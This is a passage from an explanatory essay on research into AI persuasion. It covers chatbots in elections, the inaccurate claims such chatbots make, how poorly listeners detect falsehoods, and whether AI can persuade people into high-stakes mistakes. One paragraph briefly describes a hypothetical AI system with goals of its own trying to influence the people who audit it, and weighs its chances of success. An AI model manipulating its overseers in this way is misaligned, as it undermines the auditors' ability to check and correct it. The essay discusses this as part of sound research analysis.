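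If both sides in an election have access to equally good chatbots, their effects may largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could still tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents.

### Damage without success

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can achieve goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. He uses voting as an example. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder to learn by trial and error, because no quick measurement shows whether the help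 succeeded.

On this view, limits on feedback are only partly reassuring. A campaign's chatbot could strongly shift people's immediate survey answers, have almost no effect on the election, and still leave people worse informed. At the rates Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 for the most persuasive combinations, a million conversations would contain about 6.6 million inaccurate claims. If the effect on opinion faded as it did in the later study, about a seventh of it would remain after ten months. Nobody has measured how long people remember the inaccurate claims.

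Listeners are unlikely to stop persuaders from making false claims. In the expert study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied. A penalty for false claims could help and might reduce persuasion only slightly. But somebody would have to check a very large number of claims, and a campaign that benefits from speed may not choose to do that.

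The damage is not inevitable, because current models get most of their claims right and the persuasion they replace is often misleading too. Some of the models in the expert study were more accurate on average than the humans, while others were much less accurate. Whether AI persuasion leaves people better informed will depend heavily on which models campaigns use and what those models replace.

### One person and one decision

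Averages are most useful to someone who needs to persuade many people. Suppose a test with 40,000 people per message shows that one message persuades 50% of them and another 51%. Among a million voters, the better message would win over 10,000 more. For a lobbyist who has to convince one minister, it would raise the chance of success by only one percentage point. It might not be the better message for that minister, since a message that works on most people could work badly on experienced politicians.

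The lobbyist would also learn very little from the result. If the minister says no, the argument may have been bad, or the minister may have already decided. The lobbyist can't try another argument on a second minister with the same job and history. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a similar case in AI safety, in which a system with goals of its own tries to influence the people who audit it. A small team of auditors would give it few trials, and a failed attempt could alert them.

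Some decisions that seem unique are similar across many people. A fraudster who writes to 100,000 accountants can learn what works on accountants, even though each one decides only once whether to make the payment. This is mass persuasion, with money as a fast and accurate reward. Such practice helps less when the person and the decision are more unusual.

A persuader can also learn during the conversation. Each reply shows something about what the other person believes or fears, and a language model can use that without further training. An assistant that someone uses every day could learn much more about that person by observing many small decisions before an important one. The experiments described here involved strangers and short conversations, so they provide little evidence about persuasion by a trusted assistant.

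The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They object that experiments usually ask people to give up little or nothing. The later experiments have the same limitation. A participant who gave away the whole bonus lost £1, and many people give to charity without any persuasion.

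AI systems have beaten trained humans at changing opinions and raising small donations, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns choices where people have more to lose, and it remains largely untested. A direct test would mean trying to talk people into serious mistakes, which an ethics board would be unlikely to allow. The prediction also doesn't cover many important decisions. For example, an official who approves a risky project may not know whether it is a good idea, so a persuader only has to make the uncertain arguments for it seem stronger than those against it, without overcoming the official's interests.
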